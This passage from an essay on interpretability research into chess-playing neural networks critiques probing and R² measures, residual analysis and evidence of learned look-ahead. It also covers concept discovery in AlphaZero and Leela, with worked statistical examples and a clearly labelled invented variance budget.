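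Part of the improvement over the raw input therefore shows only that the trained network stores the material difference compactly, not that the network discovered it. The same caution applies to Stockfish's total score, because material is its largest term.

### Why 0.75 isn't a share of the value estimate

The probe that produced the figure of 0.75 doesn't use the value estimate, so its R² can't measure how much of that estimate Stockfish's concepts explain.

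A probe's R² for a concept can be very different from the share of variance in the network's value that the concept explains. Suppose a layer contains two uncorrelated activations, a and b, each with a variance of 1, and the network's value is 3a + b. If a concept label equals b, a probe recovers it with an R² of 1. But the label explains only a tenth of the variance in the value, because 3a contributes 9 and b contributes 1. If the value did not depend on b, the label would explain none of its variance, and the probe's R² would still be 1.

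An R² of 0.75 for predicting Stockfish's score from the network's activations doesn't set a useful lower limit on how much of the network's value that score explains. If the value were a weighted sum of the same activations, the score could linearly explain anywhere from 0% to 75% of the value's variance. The upper limit would be 75% because the remaining quarter of the score's variance would have no linear relationship with the activations, and so none with the value. In AlphaZero, ten more layers of computation follow the tenth, so even this upper limit doesn't strictly hold.

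Scores for different concepts can't be added up, since each measures how well the network encodes a different label. Even if a hundred probes each had an R² of 0.9, the hundred labels could together explain only a small part of the network's evaluation. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that probing doesn't show how concepts relate to the network's outputs, which is why they fitted their surrogate models.

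### The same labels in Leela's networks

Outside researchers had to repeat the experiment on other networks. In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022), Hammersborg and Strümke applied the same kind of probe to agents they had trained on smaller boards. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023), they moved to full-sized chess and Leela's T30 networks, which have the same 20-block design as AlphaZero.

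The researchers tested eight yes-or-no labels, plus random ones, at 12 checkpoints. The eight included check, an attack on either queen and doubled pawns. They report a "striking similarity" to the AlphaZero results. The network came to represent check strongly first, then threats to the queens. The pawn labels were easier to recover from earlier layers.

This is good evidence that the findings about simple facts on the board aren't peculiar to one DeepMind network, but the comparison is rough because Leela's checkpoints don't correspond to particular AlphaZero training steps. The eight labels also include none of Stockfish's broad terms, so the experiment didn't test the R² of 0.75 for the total score or the late fall for threats and imbalance.

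### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe can fail only because of the researcher's choice of labels. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes research on a network that plays the board game Othello. Linear probes made many errors when predicting whether each square was black, white or empty, while probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. The researcher Neel Nanda then found that a linear probe worked well with the labels "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* reports that the same change worked for a language model trained on chess games.

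The reason, as with the bad bishop, is that the label depends on a product the network doesn't store. Let s be +1 if White is to move and −1 if Black is. Let m be +1 if a piece belongs to the side to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The piece is white when s × m is +1. A network that stores only s and m has enough information to determine the piece's colour, but no weighted sum of the two can recover it. McGrath and colleagues avoided this problem by orienting their labels to the side to move, but other labels could depend on similar products.

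A neural network makes a more sensitive probe because it can learn to multiply. But it can also learn chess relationships that the chess network never computed, so researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be.

Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), tested linear and neural-network probes on a network whose contents they could check. They trained an autoencoder to compress the 768 numbers describing a chess board into 32, then reconstruct the original numbers. The reconstruction was 99.7% accurate, so the 32 numbers must have contained nearly all the information about the board. As training continued, however, the linear probe became worse at detecting from those 32 numbers whether White had a queen. The neural-network probe followed the true trend more closely.

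A drop in a linear probe's score is therefore weak evidence that a network has lost a concept. Compression may be less of a problem in AlphaZero, whose layers are all the same size, but the linear scores alone can't show whether its later layers discard imbalance or store it differently.

### Accuracy and importance in Stockfish's network

In the same study, Pálsson and Björnsson tested whether the concepts that probes recover best are also the ones that matter most for playing well. They trained six versions of the NNUE in Stockfish 15.1, each on data that excluded all positions containing a particular concept. Each version then played 9,000 games against a network trained on all the data. They measured the concept's importance by the number of Elo points lost.

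| Concept missing from the training data | Loss in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

The researchers invented the last concept as one that should be irrelevant, and its loss is within the margin of error.

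They then trained linear, decision-tree and neural-network probes on the activations after NNUE's second layer, using a million positions from Lichess games. The next table gives the correlation between importance and three measures of the probes' success.

| Probe | Accuracy on the normal network | Accuracy lost when the concept is missing from training | Accuracy gained over an untrained network |
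|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Accuracy on the normal network, the measure closest to the AlphaZero scores, accounts for only about half of the variation in importance (0.69² = 0.48). Probes recovered the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, although the bishop pair was worth twice as much in play.

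Pálsson and Björnsson used the probe results to predict each concept's importance from the other five. Predictions based on the linear probe's accuracy were off by an average of 9.6 Elo points. Guessing the average importance of the other five would give an error of 10.2, so the linear probe's accuracy barely helped. Combining a neural-network probe with a retrained network reduced the error to 3.7.

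For the less important concepts, probes did about as well on the network that had never trained on a position containing the concept as on the one that had. A high score can therefore come from information the network represents for other purposes, such as the number of each type of piece.

With only six concepts, these correlations are very uncertain. A correlation of 0.69 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.28 to 0.96, so the small differences between the types of probe mean little. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that removing positions may also keep a network from learning other things from them. Elo points measure the effect on play with search, not a share of the evaluation. The bishop and knight pairs still clearly show that concepts with equal probe accuracy can differ in importance.

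### A transformer that plays without search

Lomasov and colleagues probed a transformer with 270 million parameters that reads a position as text and plays without search. On the expert-labelled positions from standard chess, the best probe reached 85.7% accuracy for pawn play in the centre, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was highest in the early layers and typically fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. On AlphaZero's scale, where guessing scores 0, this is a drop from about 0.7 to between 0 and 0.3.

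When the researchers trained the probes on standard chess and tested them on Chess960, accuracy fell for all six concepts and all three types of probe. They describe this as a drop of 10–20%, but the drops in their main table range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average 7.6.

Lomasov and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations and that the network relies on memorised patterns. The network has to assess moves, so its later layers may discard a description of the position after using it, as McGrath and colleagues suggested for AlphaZero. The lower accuracy on Chess960 may also arise because the probes learned features that accompany a knight outpost in standard games but not in games with shuffled starting positions.

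The small collection of labelled positions causes further problems. The neural-network probe did worst, with 57–67% accuracy on standard chess. It had over 2,000 weights to fit on fewer than 1,500 positions. In Pálsson and Björnsson's NNUE study, which used a million positions, this type of probe did slightly better than the others. Some of the "no" labels may be wrong too, because a position that an expert chose for its knight outpost can also contain an open file.

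### Why the method favours named concepts

A linear probe finds one direction in a layer's activations, so with 209 labels, McGrath and colleagues could identify at most 209 directions in each layer. Schut and colleagues counted about 8,000 in layer 19. Many of those may hardly affect the evaluation, but if some matter and have no label, no probe will test for them. McGrath and colleagues recognise this problem. Their probe scores mostly stop rising by about layer 10, and they conclude that their labels cover only the earlier part of the network and that later layers either select moves or compute features that have no label.

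Programmable labels also cover only a narrow range of human concepts. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) took its labels for Go from words in players' written comments. According to Pálsson and Björnsson, probes recovered these labels better from later layers and simple board patterns better from earlier ones. AlphaZero's later layers might therefore contain human chess ideas that players can discuss but nobody has programmed.

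Interpreting the scores introduces another bias. Researchers say that the network represents a concept when a probe predicts its label well, but they can blame the probe when it predicts the label badly. McGrath and colleagues took the high score for threats of mate as evidence about the network, but suggested that the penalty might explain the low scores for Stockfish's threats term and many pawn labels, because the penalty makes it hard to read information that is spread over many squares.

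That explanation is reasonable, as the autoencoder experiment shows, but the experiment on NNUE shows that a probe's success is ambiguous too. If researchers explain away failures and accept successes, almost no result can count against the idea that the network shares human concepts. McGrath and colleagues admit that there is no clear value of R² above which a concept is present. Researchers could treat successes and failures more evenly by training a large network to predict each label directly from the board. If that network succeeded where a flexible probe failed, the label would be learnable but missing from the layer in any form the probe could read.

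A probe can also succeed on a concept the network doesn't compute, if the network computes something correlated with it. Suppose the network doesn't compute mobility but does compute an unfamiliar quantity, u, that has a correlation of 0.8 with mobility. A probe for mobility can use u to reach an R² of 0.64. The researchers would then conclude that the network represents mobility, and they would miss u because it has no label. This could happen often, because most named chess concepts are related to which side is winning, and any strong network has to keep track of that.

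Composite labels add another complication because they include somebody's opinion of each feature's value. A probe that recovers Stockfish's total score does not show that the network represents everything in the formula, such as king safety and mobility. Material had a share of 0.57 in Stockfish 14.1's handcrafted score, so a probe could probably get most of the way to 0.75 by recovering material alone. If the probe does badly, researchers can say that the network disagrees with Stockfish about the features' value, as McGrath and colleagues did for some positions with a queen under attack. Researchers can therefore use a composite label to support the claim that the network has human concepts whether the probe scores high or low.

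### Replies to these objections

The researchers tested their probes on positions they hadn't used for fitting. A good score there shows that a probe has found a real regularity, but not which one, because a quantity that accompanies mobility in the training games will also accompany it in other games from the same database. McGrath and colleagues make this point themselves. Testing on a different kind of position, such as Chess960, is a stricter check, but a lower score could then come from either the probe or the network.

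The random-number baseline, like shuffled labels, can reveal a mistake in the data. But its score would be zero whatever the network contained, so it can't show whether a probe is reading the named concept or something correlated with it. The untrained network is a more informative baseline, because a higher score after training must come from something the network learned, though that may not be the concept named in the label. In the NNUE study, subtracting the untrained network's accuracy slightly lowered the correlation with importance.

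Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, used stricter controls to study an AlphaZero-style network for Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. For each board containing a pattern, they made a similar one with the pattern's pieces scattered, so a probe couldn't succeed by counting pieces. They also trained probes on boards whose cells were all shuffled the same way, which kept the information but destroyed its meaning in the game. They then subtracted these probes' accuracy from that of the probes trained on normal boards. Chess researchers could make similar pairs for patterns such as forks, but it is harder to change king safety or mobility without changing anything else.

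McGrath and colleagues used the same positions, labels and fitting method for every checkpoint, so a change in the score between checkpoints must come from the network. The sharp rise around 32,000 steps is therefore good evidence that AlphaZero learned something related to the labels at that stage. But as the network became stronger, it would probably have become better at computing unfamiliar quantities that predict the result at the same time, and the scores for labels correlated with those quantities would have risen too.

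Researchers can find out more by testing whether the network uses a concept. Lovering and colleagues set up Hex positions that a Hex-playing network could win only by playing the right moves in a particular pattern. By the end of training, it could win with every helpful pattern they tested, although they didn't check whether failing to recognise a pattern caused mistakes in play. Sandmann and colleagues measured, without probes, how the moves favoured by each of Leela's layers would change the terms in Stockfish 8's evaluation. This shows which concepts the moves tend to improve, but the network could favour those moves for other reasons.

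The most direct test is to change the activations. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) does this for pins against the king in the transformer that Lomasov and colleagues studied. A linear probe detected pins far better than probes trained on the raw board, on an untrained network's activations or with random labels. Shifting the activations in the direction associated with pins also changed the network's value output. By the usual standards, this would be strong evidence that the network uses the concept of a pin.

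However, an equally large shift in another direction had a bigger effect. That direction represented a broader pattern, a king in line with a bishop, rook or queen, and was almost at right angles to the first. So neither the probe's accuracy nor the change in value could show that the concept of a pin was responsible. Shifting the activations also rarely changed the recommended move, and it had the most effect in a different layer from the one where the probe was most accurate.

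Even this test starts from a label. To measure the advantage of named concepts, researchers could adapt the arbitrary-function control used with surrogate models. They would also probe for many arbitrary properties of the board, such as having exactly five pawns on dark squares, matched to the named concepts for frequency and for how hard they are to compute from the board. If probes recovered the arbitrary properties just as well, a high score for a named concept would be weak evidence that the network had singled it out. McGrath and colleagues' random numbers can't serve as this control because they are unrelated to the board.

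## Reading the residual: tactical errors and look-ahead

Residuals are more open-ended than probes because the positions with the largest prediction errors may share a feature that nobody thought to label. In chess, that feature is likely to be tactical, such as a capture or threat that Stockfish's old evaluation terms leave for the search to find.

### Twelve positions with a queen to take

McGrath and colleagues published the only residual analysis of AlphaZero's network. They used a probe to predict Stockfish 8's total score from the activations after the tenth layer, then picked out the test positions where the squared error was above the 99.95th percentile, about 15 of the 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe predicted a score more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen, often without losing its own.

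The mismatch was greatest halfway through a queen trade. Stockfish's static score doesn't account for the coming recapture, but if AlphaZero's activations already reflect it, a probe that reads them will predict a roughly level score.

Chance is a very unlikely explanation. Even if White could take Black's queen in one position in ten, a random dozen would contain only about one such position. McGrath and colleagues also report that this was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried, and that they didn't tune the cutoff. They then used t-SNE to map the layer's activations so that similar positions lie close together. The outliers clustered on this map, while many other clusters of positions with extreme scores contained no outliers. The network therefore seems to represent these positions similarly for some reason other than their score.

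However, this residual comes from a probe of Stockfish's score, not from a surrogate model of AlphaZero's value estimate. A surrogate model should go wrong in the same kinds of positions, but in the opposite direction. When White can take a queen, Stockfish's score is lower than the probe predicts, while AlphaZero's value estimate should be higher than a surrogate model predicts.

The analysis also doesn't show how much of any residual is tactical, because a few extreme errors may add up to very little. If each of the 15 errors were six times the root mean square error, they would make up 15 × 6² ÷ 30,000, or 1.8%, of the probe's total squared error. Captures of undefended knights and pawns are much more common than captures of queens and could add up to far more, but McGrath and colleagues didn't look for them. They expected many of the other errors to be simple failures of the probe.

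### When NNUE and the old formula disagree about who is ahead

In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson selected positions where Stockfish 14.1's NNUE and its handcrafted evaluation gave a clear advantage to opposite sides, then looked for common themes. NNUE generally evaluated threats more accurately, including forks, mating attacks and pawns that might promote. Some of these threats would take several moves to carry out, and the handcrafted evaluation would have needed a search to find them.

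These threats are less immediate than the hanging queens in the AlphaZero analysis, which fits how NNUE learns. Its trainer drops most positions where the best move is a capture but keeps those where the best move is a quiet move that creates a fork.

Pálsson and Björnsson don't say how many positions they examined or how often each theme occurred, and they didn't check how common the same themes are where the evaluations agree. The disagreements between the two scores also differ from a surrogate model's residual, because a surrogate refits the weights of the handcrafted terms. Refitting could remove some of the disagreements, such as those that arise because the formula exaggerates the danger to a king.

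The examples bear on a dispute about where tactical knowledge comes from. McGrath and colleagues found that probes for a threat of mate became more accurate throughout AlphaZero's network. They took this as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead, and linked it to training the network to output move probabilities, which pushes it to anticipate the consequences of its moves. NNUE doesn't output move probabilities, so Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that a network can learn such tactics from evaluation alone.

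They are right about that, but neither result requires look-ahead. A network could learn to recognise a threat of mate from the current arrangement of the pieces. Better evidence requires changing a network's activations and measuring the effect on its output.

### Look-ahead in the choice of moves

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues ran such experiments on a Leela transformer in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The transformer keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the transformer solved but a much weaker network did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a white rook gives mate on h4. If the transformer takes the rook move into account when it chooses the knight move, interfering with its activations for h4 should make it less likely to play the knight move.

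For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the solution but hardly affected the weaker network's choice. They then copied the activations for a single square from the changed position into the network's run on the original one. Doing this in layer 10 for the square where the third move ends (counting both sides' moves) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the largest reduction in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

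The researchers also found an attention head (a component that passes information between squares) that often carried it from the third move's destination back to the first's. Blocking this one connection out of about 1.5 million reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

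These interventions are strong evidence of look-ahead, but only in unusually difficult positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, the first two moves end on the same square, often because the opponent takes a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues tested only whether the network represents a single line of play, not whether it compares several.

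*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves of longer puzzles. Probes identified the seventh move's destination with low accuracy, though better than for a random network. The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The attention head from the earlier study mattered most when the opponent's reply was a capture on the first move's destination. When the first three moves ended on three different squares, no single head had a strong effect. In 609 other puzzles with two promising lines, interfering with the squares of one line often made the network switch to the other, which suggests that it considers alternatives.

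Lin, Jin and colleagues studied a newer Leela network, BT4, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). They approximated each of its layers with a large set of features, only 30 of which are active on any square, and switched features off to see which affected the probability of a given move. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, features for a rook attack on h4 helped lead the network to move the knight to g6, which is consistent with the earlier findings.

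They then compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. On average, only 7% of all the features in the two sets appeared in both, so the network apparently assesses candidate moves largely in parallel. However, in some layers the approximation misses more than a fifth of the variance in the original output.

Look-ahead doesn't guarantee a good move. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 difficult puzzles that Leela solved at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. They repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects. The late layers tended to replace sacrifices and checks with safer moves. Changing the activations in one late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the correct moves.

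### How much of this reaches the value estimate

Most of this evidence concerns the network's choice of moves, but a surrogate model of the value estimate has to explain a separate output. Cruz studied only the move output. Lin and colleagues found a feature that is mostly active when the value estimate is above 0.8, but they traced the causes of moves rather than of value estimates.

Leela's move and value outputs share the same 15 layers, so look-ahead could influence both. In an appendix, Jenner and colleagues repeated their interventions and found a similar pattern when they measured the change in the network's winning chances instead of the probability of the correct move. Disabling the same attention head reduced the log odds of a win by 0.49, which would lower a 50% chance to 38%. Another head, in the last layer, was especially important for the value output. These results are the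 most direct evidence that look-ahead affects Leela's evaluation, although they come from the same selected puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues' finding that the value output favoured the correct move in 97.0% of the overridden puzzles is easy to misread, because it comes from positions in which the move has already been played. The value output for the puzzle position itself is much less impressive:

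| Puzzles | Win | Draw | Loss | Value from −1 to +1 | Win after the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | −0.15 | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | +0.48 | 88.6% |

In the overridden puzzles, the network on average rates the side to move as slightly worse, although that side has a winning move. In one example that begins with a rook sacrifice, the value output gives the player a 4.5% chance of winning before the sacrifice and 97.9% after it. Even in the solved puzzles, the average chance of winning rises by 26 percentage points after the correct move is played.

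The value estimate therefore contains only part of what a search would find. If it accounts for a winning sacrifice, the residual will be large, but if it doesn't, the residual may be small because the estimate may be close to what static concepts predict. The residual can thus reveal tactics that influence the network's evaluation, but not those that have no effect on it.

### Testing a value residual for tactics

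Researchers could measure the tactical share with a public Leela network and an old version of Stockfish. For each position, they would need the surrogate model's residual and a second number:

tactical difference = score after a shallow search − static score

Both scores should come from Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation, converted to the scale from −1 to +1 before the subtraction. In a quiet position, the difference is close to zero. Suppose material is level but the side to move can win a queen for a pawn. The static score is 0, and the search score is +8 pawns, or about +0.90 on the Lichess curve. If the surrogate model predicts +0.05 and the network's value estimate is +0.85, the residual is 0.80 and the tactical difference is 0.90.

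The researchers would then regress the residual on the tactical difference. A slope close to 1 would mean that the value estimate includes nearly everything that the search finds but the concept labels don't cover. A slope close to 0 would mean either that the value estimate leaves out these tactics or that the labels already cover them. The regression's R² is the share of the residual's variance that the tactical difference predicts.

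Using Leela's own search score minus its value estimate as the tactical difference would be a mistake, because it would create a negative correlation with the residual that has nothing to do with tactics. If a quirk of the network made the value estimate 0.1 too high, the residual would rise by 0.1 and the difference would fall by 0.1.

Overlap between the tactical difference and the labels causes a subtler error. Stockfish's threats term, for example, partly predicts the difference. If a linear model's labels together predict 20% of the variance in the difference, regressing the residual on the difference will show only 80% of the improvement that adding it to the model would bring. Refitting the surrogate model with the tactical difference as an extra input avoids this problem. The surrogate should also be flexible enough to capture interactions between the concepts, so that their effects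 aren't attributed to search.

The search has to be shallow, because a deep one would make every accurate evaluation by the network look tactical, even in slow endgames. Researchers could start by searching only captures, then add searches of four and eight moves to see how quickly the improvement levels off. As a control, they could repeat the test with searches that count only material, so that Stockfish's evaluation of king safety or mobility a few moves later isn't mistaken for tactics.

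Another check would be to compare quiet and sharp positions, counting a position as sharp if the capture search changes its static score by more than some threshold. If much of the residual is tactical, the average squared residual should be considerably larger in sharp positions, and adding the search scores should reduce it mainly there. R² would be less suitable for this comparison because the two groups may differ in variance.

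### An invented variance budget

The following numbers are invented to show how the results would fit together. Suppose the value estimates have a variance of 0.200 and a flexible model of the concept labels has a mean squared error of 0.070 on new games. The share explained is 65%. Quiet positions make up 80% of the sample and have a mean squared error of 0.045, while the error for sharp positions is 0.170:

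0.8 × 0.045 + 0.2 × 0.170 = 0.070

Adding the capture search reduces the error for sharp positions to 0.070 but doesn't change it for quiet ones, so the overall error falls to 0.050. The deeper searches then reduce it to 0.038.

Other checks can identify parts of the residual that are neither tactical nor conceptual. Leela's input includes earlier positions from the game. Researchers can fill those slots with copies of the current position, as Sandmann and colleagues did in one check, and measure how much the value estimate changes. They can also compare the network with one from a separate training run. If the two networks' quirks are unrelated and equally large, researchers can estimate the variance due to one network's quirks as half the average squared difference between the two networks' value estimates.

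| Source of variance | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels, flexible model | 0.130 | 65% |
| Captures | 0.020 | 10% |
| Other tactics within four moves | 0.008 | 4% |
| Other tactics within eight moves | 0.004 | 2% |
| Earlier positions in the input | 0.002 | 1% |
| Quirks of one training run | 0.010 | 5% |
| Still unexplained | 0.026 | 13% |
| **Total** | **0.200** | **100%** |

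In this example, the concepts leave 35% of the variance unexplained, but tactics account for 16 percentage points of that. Most club players would spot many of the captures, so calling that part superhuman understanding would be misleading. Only 13% might reflect unlabelled regularities, and some of that may instead come from crude labels or from tactics that take more than eight moves.

As with overlapping concepts, the split depends on the order of the steps, and adding the search scores first would give tactics a larger share. The budget also assumes that the last two checks measure variance that the earlier steps haven't explained. In real data they could overlap, for instance if the previous position helps the network notice a threat.

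### Why agreement with search doesn't show that the network searches

Even if the tactical difference predicted half of the residual, that would not show that the network carries out a small search of its own. Training alone could produce the correlation, because these networks learn from games and scores that search produced. A network that had memorised thousands of typical forks and pins would give many of the same values as a search without calculating any future moves.

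Any accurate forecast also has to agree with a search to some extent. If the network chose the moves, the expected result from a position would equal the average of the expected results after each possible move, weighted by the probability of playing that move. A table of the correct expected results for every position would satisfy this rule exactly, even though looking up a number involves no search.

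Sandmann and colleagues tested how well Leela follows the rule. In the overridden puzzles, the value output gave an average winning chance of 21.6%, while the weighted average over the next positions was 23.0%. In the solved puzzles, the figures were 63.0% and 70.4%. The close match in the overridden puzzles shows that the value output is fairly consistent with the network's own move probabilities, but it doesn't show how the network computes that output.

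The network's mistakes are more informative. Lin and colleagues tested BT4 without search on puzzles with a forced mate:

| Moves to mate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 99.6% | 97.0% | 89.0% | 77.6% | 70.7% |

BT4 can miss a mate in one, which a program that tried every legal move would always find. In one position, White could give mate with the queen on h7, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture. Removing White's own pawn on g2, which had nothing to do with the mate, raised the probability to 91.7%. Switching off a single feature that detects the pawn had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network overrated its defensive position. Whatever the cause, its choice of move depended on a pawn that would not have affected the result of a search for mate.

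Interfering with the representation of a future move changed the network's output, so the intervention experiments support a stronger claim than correlations can. But a search also has to consider the opponent's replies and compare the resulting positions. Cruz found that activations on the destination squares of the opponent's moves had little direct effect when those squares differed from the destinations of the player's moves, although probes could find some information about them. The evidence that the network considers alternative lines comes from a small set of puzzles and concerns only its choice of moves.

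The tactical share of a value residual doesn't depend on the answer to this question. Two networks could assign identical values to each position even if one recognised every fork by its shape and the other worked through the captures one by one. The regression would then produce the same result for both.

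## Searching for concepts that nobody has labelled

Probes need labels, so some researchers instead look for regularities in a network's activations and then try to name them. Several of these regularities clearly concern chess, and four leading grandmasters may have learned from some of them. But the studies mostly measure effects on the choice of moves, so it remains unclear how much of the value estimate the regularities would explain.

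### Thirty-six patterns in each block

The researchers who probed AlphaZero also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes a large table of numbers with a small set of recurring patterns. In each of the network's 20 blocks, every square of the board has 256 activations, none of them negative. The method approximates these as a weighted sum:

activations of a square ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + ω₃₆f₃₆

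Each pattern f is a list of 256 numbers that stays the same for all squares and positions, while the weights ω vary. Neither the numbers nor the weights can be negative, so the patterns can't cancel each other out. The researchers fitted the patterns to 10,000 positions, then drew the weights as shading on 50 randomly chosen boards.

Some of the 720 patterns made sense. One in the first block shows diagonal moves of up to three squares. Another, in the third block, counts how many enemy pieces can move to each square. A third seems to shade good destinations more darkly, including the square of an enemy queen that can be captured without loss.

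The researchers couldn't interpret most of the patterns in the later blocks, where unfamiliar concepts seem most likely. They judged the patterns by eye and acknowledged that an interpretation needs a quantitative test. With 36 weights on each of 64 squares, the method can represent at most 2,304 independent directions, far fewer than the roughly 8,000 that Schut and colleagues counted in a late layer. It also favours patterns with large activations, whether or not they affect the evaluation.

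### Comparing AlphaZero's preferred lines with rejected ones

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used AlphaZero's search to decide which concepts to look for. They reasoned that when the search ranks one line of play above another, some concept should be more strongly present in the higher-ranked line, or more weakly present if the plan is to prevent something.

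The researchers generated 1,308 AlphaZero games from various openings and kept 3,974 positions where the final network and a version 75 Elo points weaker preferred different moves. This focused the search for concepts on ideas AlphaZero learned late in training. For each position, they took the preferred line and one or more rejected lines, each five or ten moves deep. A rejected line had to have a value at least 0.20 lower than the preferred line, clearly fewer search visits, or both.

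A concept is then a direction v in the activations of one layer, which the researchers find by solving

minimise Σ|vᵢ|, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every depth t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activations t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is those at the same depth in a rejected line. Minimising the sum of the absolute weights keeps most weights at zero. Setting every weight to zero satisfies all the conditions as printed, but that solution is useless, so the actual program presumably requires the preferred line to score higher by some margin.

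Suppose the margin is 1 and the layer has only two activations. One move into the preferred line, the first activation is 0.5 higher than in the rejected line and the second is 0.2 higher. A move later, the first is 0.4 higher but the second is 0.3 lower. The solution is v = (2.5, 0), which gives differences of 1.25 and 1. It gives the second activation zero weight, since that activation isn't consistently higher in the preferred line.

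The researchers checked the method by applying versions of it to concepts that already had labels. In the last layer before the network splits into its two outputs, the conditions held for 99% of test comparisons for the presence of a piece, 92% for strategic themes such as open files, and 76% for Stockfish's terms, compared with about 50% for guessing. Shifting the activations along the more accurate strategic directions also helped the network solve puzzles on the same themes, so at least some of these directions affect its moves.

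However, a direction could meet the conditions without representing a separate idea. The preferred line usually has the higher value, so a direction that only tracked who is winning could qualify. Filtering the candidates, the next step, is therefore especially important.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

The teachability filter tests whether a direction helps another network learn. The researchers collect positions that satisfy the conditions for a direction and split them into training and test sets. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that chooses the same move as the final network in fewer than 20% of those positions. It trains to match the final network's move probabilities on the training set, and the researchers measure how often the two networks agree on the test set.

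For comparison, another copy of the student trains on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the examples Schut and colleagues published in the 2025 journal version, students that trained on a concept's positions improved more on that concept. After 50 passes through a small training set, they reached a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

The students that trained on a concept's positions also improved more on random positions, so part of their advantage may come from generally better training material rather than from the concept itself.

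The novelty filter compares two sets of directions, one from the activations for human games and the other from those for AlphaZero's games. It tries to rebuild v from the k most important directions in each set:

novelty = error with k human-game directions − error with k AlphaZero-game directions

A concept passes if this value is positive for every k the researchers tried. The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both.

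The novelty score is imperfect evidence that a concept is new to humans. The researchers found the candidates in positions from AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games may reconstruct them better than directions from human games, even if the ideas are familiar. A fairer test would also search for concepts in human games and count how many the filter wrongly accepts as new. A direction could also be rare in human games because people seldom reach the relevant positions, even if a grandmaster would know how to play them.

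### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, without the concepts' names or descriptions. They had two hours to solve four puzzles per concept, an hour to study AlphaZero's main lines for the same puzzles, and then two hours to solve four new puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's comments showed that the reasoning was wrong.

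| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +1 |
| **Total** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 52 (46%)** | **+11** |

The journal article gives the fourth player's later score as 7 out of 15. This is probably a misprint for 7 out of 16, which fits both the article's stated improvement of 6% and the percentages in the preprint.

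For one concept, the player solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the later four. In one of the first four, the player moved a bishop directly to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5 to provoke a pawn move to h6, then retreated it to e3. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This works only because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed; otherwise White would be losing. The player called AlphaZero's bishop move "clever".

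### How strong is the evidence?

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The average is right (11 ÷ 13), but the standard error looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Because each change is a whole number of puzzles, the smallest standard error consistent with these figures is about 0.32. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles, so the gain would still be statistically significant, but the estimate would be much less precise. A simpler test that counts only rises and falls gives a p-value of 0.11, which isn't significant by the usual standard.

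These calculations treat the 13 concepts as independent, although they came from only four people. The researchers call their work a proof of concept and say that firm statistical conclusions would require a larger study.

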